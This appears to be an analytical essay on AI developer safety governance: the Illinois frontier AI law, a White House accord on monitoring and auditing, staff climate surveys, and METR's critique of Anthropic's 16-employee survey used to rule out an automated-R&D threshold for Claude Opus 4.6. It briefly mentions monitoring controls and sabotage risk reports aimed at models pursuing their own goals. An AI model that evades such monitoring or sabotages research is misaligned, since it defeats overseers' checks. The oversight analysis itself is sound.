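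The audit requirements in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, do not mention culture or staff surveys. The closest item is an assessment of whether the company has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out its controls. To check whether the head of safety is empowered, an auditor might ask her whether she has ever delayed a release and what happened to her afterwards.

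A developer could also choose to bring a climate survey into the audit. The engrossed bill requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor checks compliance. If a developer commits to an annual staff survey in its framework, the auditor must check that the survey took place. If it also commits to a score of at least 75 per cent, a score of 74 per cent breaches the framework, and the company risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. A cautious legal department would presumably remove the target score and might well remove the survey too.

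The Illinois law provides more for individual concerns than for surveys. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes an anonymous internal reporting process. The company must update the person who raised a concern every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Under the engrossed bill, a director who has been accused doesn't receive that summary. Directors can investigate a concern about a specific model more easily than a survey score of 70 per cent. But the process covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have no right to use it.

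On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

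Safety culture is not among these four commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring the outside auditor to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A monitoring system can pass that test even if the people who watch it are afraid to report what they see. The board committee receives reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, but the accord gives other staff no way to reach it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could later include culture.

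These rules and pledges allow a developer to publish a climate score or tie pay to one, but none requires it. A company that signed the European code and relied on a survey as evidence might have to show the results to the AI Office, even if it never published them, because signatories must keep records of how they manage systemic risk and produce them on request.

### A staff survey as safety evidence

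Anthropic used a staff survey when deciding which safeguards the model Claude Opus 4.6 needed before its release in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do AI research and development (R&D) unaided might speed up AI progress dangerously. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

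Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could rule out that a model had reached the threshold, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. According to the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, released with the model, the company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, also has a section on an "internal model use survey".

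According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with the tools available then or in the near future. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

The answers were not unanimous at first. Anthropic disclosed that five of the 16 respondents had chosen something other than "unlikely" when the survey asked whether, with modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company contacted these five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

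METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a fuller account in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so it considered "none of the participants" inaccurate. Eleven of the 16 participants (69 per cent) had given the reassuring answer at first, and 15 (94 per cent) had given it about the same model after the follow-up.

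Anthropic had a fair reason to ask the five respondents again, because people who misunderstand a question give useless answers. METR saw no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, although it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up with only one side can bias a result even when everyone is honest. Suppose 16 people answer, five saying "likely" and 11 saying "unlikely", and three people in each group have misread the question. If the company corrects all six mistakes, the count for "likely" stays at five. If it contacts only the five who said "likely", the count falls to two. Contacting everybody, or a random selection from both groups, would avoid this bias.

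METR's more serious objections concerned the question. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50 per cent, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at one in a thousand. A company needs to distinguish between those two cases to show that a catastrophic risk is very low.

Respondents could also tell from the survey's wording which answer would be convenient. Its opening line described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards, and the key question was under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could nudge people towards understating the model's abilities, though it considered the problem minor. It also doubted that staff can judge them well, because its own experiments had shown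 that software developers struggle to estimate AI's effect on their work.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If 17 per cent of a large staff thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an extra answer option for a chance below 1 per cent. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model substantially automating a risky field of research. It thought Anthropic's published evidence alone would not have been enough to support that conclusion.

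Other commentators objected to how much weight the survey carried. Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a two-part review of the system card, though he added that every other company's system was worse. In the second part, he wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose but that its process was breaking down. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the decision rested mainly on a 16-person survey and impressions instead of hard evidence from tests.

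Anthropic's defence is partly that nothing better was available. It described the threshold as very high, since a model has to do the whole job, not just most of the short tasks in it. It said that judgements about long-term work may have to rely more on experts as models become too capable for the tests. It also wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

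Anthropic had also made less depend on the survey answers. With the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable model, expressly to avoid relying on subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed that threshold. It would therefore have to write the report even if all 16 employees answered "unlikely". Critics of rewards similarly recommend making consequences independent of the answers to climate surveys. The survey still mattered because it helped Anthropic conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

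A climate survey would be harder for outsiders to check. METR could set the staff's opinions aside because it and thousands of customers could test the model. But nobody outside a company can test whether its engineers feel able to oppose a release. An auditor would need records that only the company holds, such as the minutes of a disputed decision and the messages that led up to it.

### Small teams, shares and confidentiality

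Several features of AI developers could make a climate score harder to interpret than at an industrial site or a hospital. Some are documented, and others are inferred from how such companies work.

Anthropic could identify its survey respondents, and it sent direct messages to the five who had given the unwelcome answers. Identifying them did no obvious harm in a survey about a model, and METR's review mentions no promise of anonymity. A climate survey run the same way would reveal to managers which employees thought the company was unsafe.

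Anonymity would probably be hard to protect among safety specialists, even if a company tried. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities may have only eight members. If the company reports that 92 of the 120 people in its research division are favourable, and a separate chart shows 90 of the 112 who work outside that team, anyone can subtract to find that only two of the eight are favourable. Frequent surveys carry a similar risk. If a team's result changes from seven out of ten to seven out of nine after one person leaves, her former colleagues can guess that she was not one of the seven.

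A more speculative problem is that technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a bad culture rating that delayed a release could cost the respondents money. An employee with $1 million in shares would lose $20,000 if the delay cut the company's value by 2 per cent. A contractor's crew is in a similar position when their jobs depend on the firm's score.

Employees who own shares in their company may be tempted to give flattering answers, but one answer among 440 changes the score by less than a quarter of a point, which does very little to protect the value of their shares. The temptation is greater in a group of 16, where one answer moves the score by six points. Shares may also encourage candour, because somebody who expects to hold them for ten years has a lot to lose from a disaster. METR's review does not discuss whether Anthropic's respondents held shares, so any effect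 on that survey is conjecture. The Illinois bill bars auditors who have a financial interest in the developer, but the same rule could hardly apply to employees answering a staff survey.

Some confidentiality terms for auditors are public. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could ask for redactions and, because the arrangement was a pilot, could also veto publication. METR disclosed these terms, reported that nothing was redacted, and said it wanted to remove the general veto in future. Under the Illinois bill, a developer can require its auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking, but it must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

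Confidentiality terms may keep staff from telling a surveyor or auditor what they think, but this is an inference. The Illinois bill forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not mention reports to an outside survey firm, and it is unclear how far it protects former staff, since it defines a covered employee by the job they do. The European code is broader in one respect, because its example about retaliation applies to "any person" who gives the authorities information from work done for the company. A careful auditor would ask the company for a written waiver before interviewing former staff.

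### When the critics leave

A climate score covers only the staff who are still there to answer the survey. At a hypothetical AI developer, all 500 staff answer honestly and 350 are favourable, so the score is 70 per cent. Then 60 of the 150 critics resign, perhaps because they think the company releases models too quickly. The score rises to 350 out of 440, or about 80 per cent, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

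| What happens | Favourable | Staff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anybody leaves | 350 | 500 | 70% |
| 60 critics leave | 350 | 440 | 80% |
| 60 people with typical views leave | 308 | 440 | 70% |
| 60 favourable people leave | 290 | 440 | 66% |
| 60 critics leave and the company hires 160 people, 85% of them favourable | 486 | 600 | 81% |

Turnover of 12 per cent, or 60 people out of 500, would not alarm a board because many companies would consider it ordinary. But this company has lost two in five of its critics. A target also makes the departures convenient, because 34 of them are enough to lift the score past 75 per cent. A manager can benefit without pushing anybody out, simply by making little effort to persuade critics to stay.

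The rise from 70 to 80 per cent does not show whether the climate got better or worse. Those who resigned may have been the people most willing to object in meetings, and those who remain have seen that objecting led nowhere. The critics may also have been wrong, or their departure may have ended a quarrel that was distracting everyone from safety work.

An auditor can estimate how much departures could have raised the score by dividing the old score by the share of staff who stayed. Here the result is 0.70 / 0.88, or about 80 per cent, which is the highest score departures could produce if nobody changed their mind and nobody new arrived. A rise to 80 per cent is therefore not evidence of improvement by itself, but a rise to 90 would need another explanation. The method fails if the company has hired many people, so the auditor should ask for newcomers' answers separately.

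A better comparison uses the same people in both years. Among the 440 who stayed, 350 were favourable before the resignations and 350 afterwards, so their score was 80 per cent both times. To calculate this, somebody has to link each person's answers from one survey to the next, which weakens anonymity. An outside survey firm could keep the linking codes, provided staff believed it would never hand them over. The firm could also survey people as they leave and report their answers beside the main score.

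These figures are invented and aren't evidence that any AI developer's score has risen this way. The arithmetic applies to any employer, but it matters more where dissatisfied specialists can easily find another job, as seems likely for AI researchers, and where hiring is fast enough for newcomers to reduce the weight of longer-serving staff's doubts in the score.

### How each position would use a score

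The three positions on climate scores lead to different instructions for the people who supervise an AI developer.

| Position | Board | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set targets on the score | Sets a level for each large division and questions executives who miss it, perhaps with a small part of their bonus at stake | Checks who answered, who has left and whether the questions changed | Expects a minimum share of staff to be comfortable raising concerns |
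| Measure it but never reward it | Reads the answers by group and asks what managers did about them | Confirms that the survey took place and that the company acted on it | Asks for proof of the survey and the action, whatever the score |
| Do not let a score stand for culture | Treats the answers as staff opinion and looks into particular decisions | Interviews dissenters and leavers, and reads the records of disputed releases | Refuses a score as proof of good culture and challenges companies that advertise one |

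The case for targets is in one way stronger at an AI developer than at a factory. A plant manager can look at injury counts, but an AI developer may have no comparable count of the harms that matter most. Executives also have strong reasons to attend to revenue and release dates, which are easy to measure. If the board sets a target for staff's willingness to raise concerns, the head of research has a reason to ask about it before a release.

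Nobody knows what score a safe AI developer would have. The correlation of about 0.3 between climate scores and injuries comes from other kinds of workplace. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that weak, researchers would need scores and later incidents from about 85 companies. The European Commission says a small number of companies provide the most advanced models. With ten companies, even a correlation of 0.6 would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A regulator who required a score of 75 per cent would be choosing that figure almost arbitrarily, and companies would have a reason to manage their scores towards it.

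Supporters could reply that a target can make executives pay attention even if its level isn't scientifically correct. This argument works better for a board, which can change the figure next year and ask for the reasons behind it, than for a regulator, which has to treat companies equally and defend the threshold in court.

Critics of rewards could use existing arrangements. The board committee in the White House accord could read survey answers alongside the auditors' reports, and directors in Illinois will already receive staff concerns every quarter. A regulator could change the European indicator to give companies credit for running an anonymous survey and documenting their response, whatever staff said. An auditor could confirm to the regulator that the company had done both without disclosing the score, which would remove one reason to inflate it.

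The objection that a private score is easy to ignore applies especially to a company racing its competitors. Suppose the committee learns, a week before a major release, that 40 per cent of the evaluation team are uncomfortable raising concerns. Delay would cost a lot of money, and no rule would require anyone to act on the survey. The committee might note the result and ask for an update next quarter, when the model would already have millions of users.

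A board could address some of this by requiring managers to answer every relevant staff concern in writing before each major release. This would oblige them to respond without rewarding a high score. But the answers could become routine, and an auditor would have to read them to find out whether any thought had gone into them.

People who think no score can represent culture would examine specific decisions instead. An auditor could choose three releases on which staff disagreed, interview those who lost the argument, including any who have since left, and trace what happened to their objections. A regulator who shared this view might be able to use the Illinois bill to challenge a company that advertised its safety culture as a percentage. The bill prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company might violate it by advertising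 a score that it knew had risen because critics resigned. The bill exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and no court has decided how these provisions apply to culture scores.

This approach gives the auditor a lot of discretion, and outsiders can check little of the work. Two competent auditors might read the same dispute differently, one as healthy argument and the other as managers wearing down an engineer. The evidence is confidential, the developer pays the auditor, and an awkward finding can be softened before publication. Outsiders can at least compare a score with last year's and ask why it changed. The Illinois bill would help a little, because it would bar developers from tying the auditor's fee to the findings and require the auditor to describe its methods and the kind of information it used. But readers of the redacted report would still have to take the auditor's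 word for what the dissenters said.
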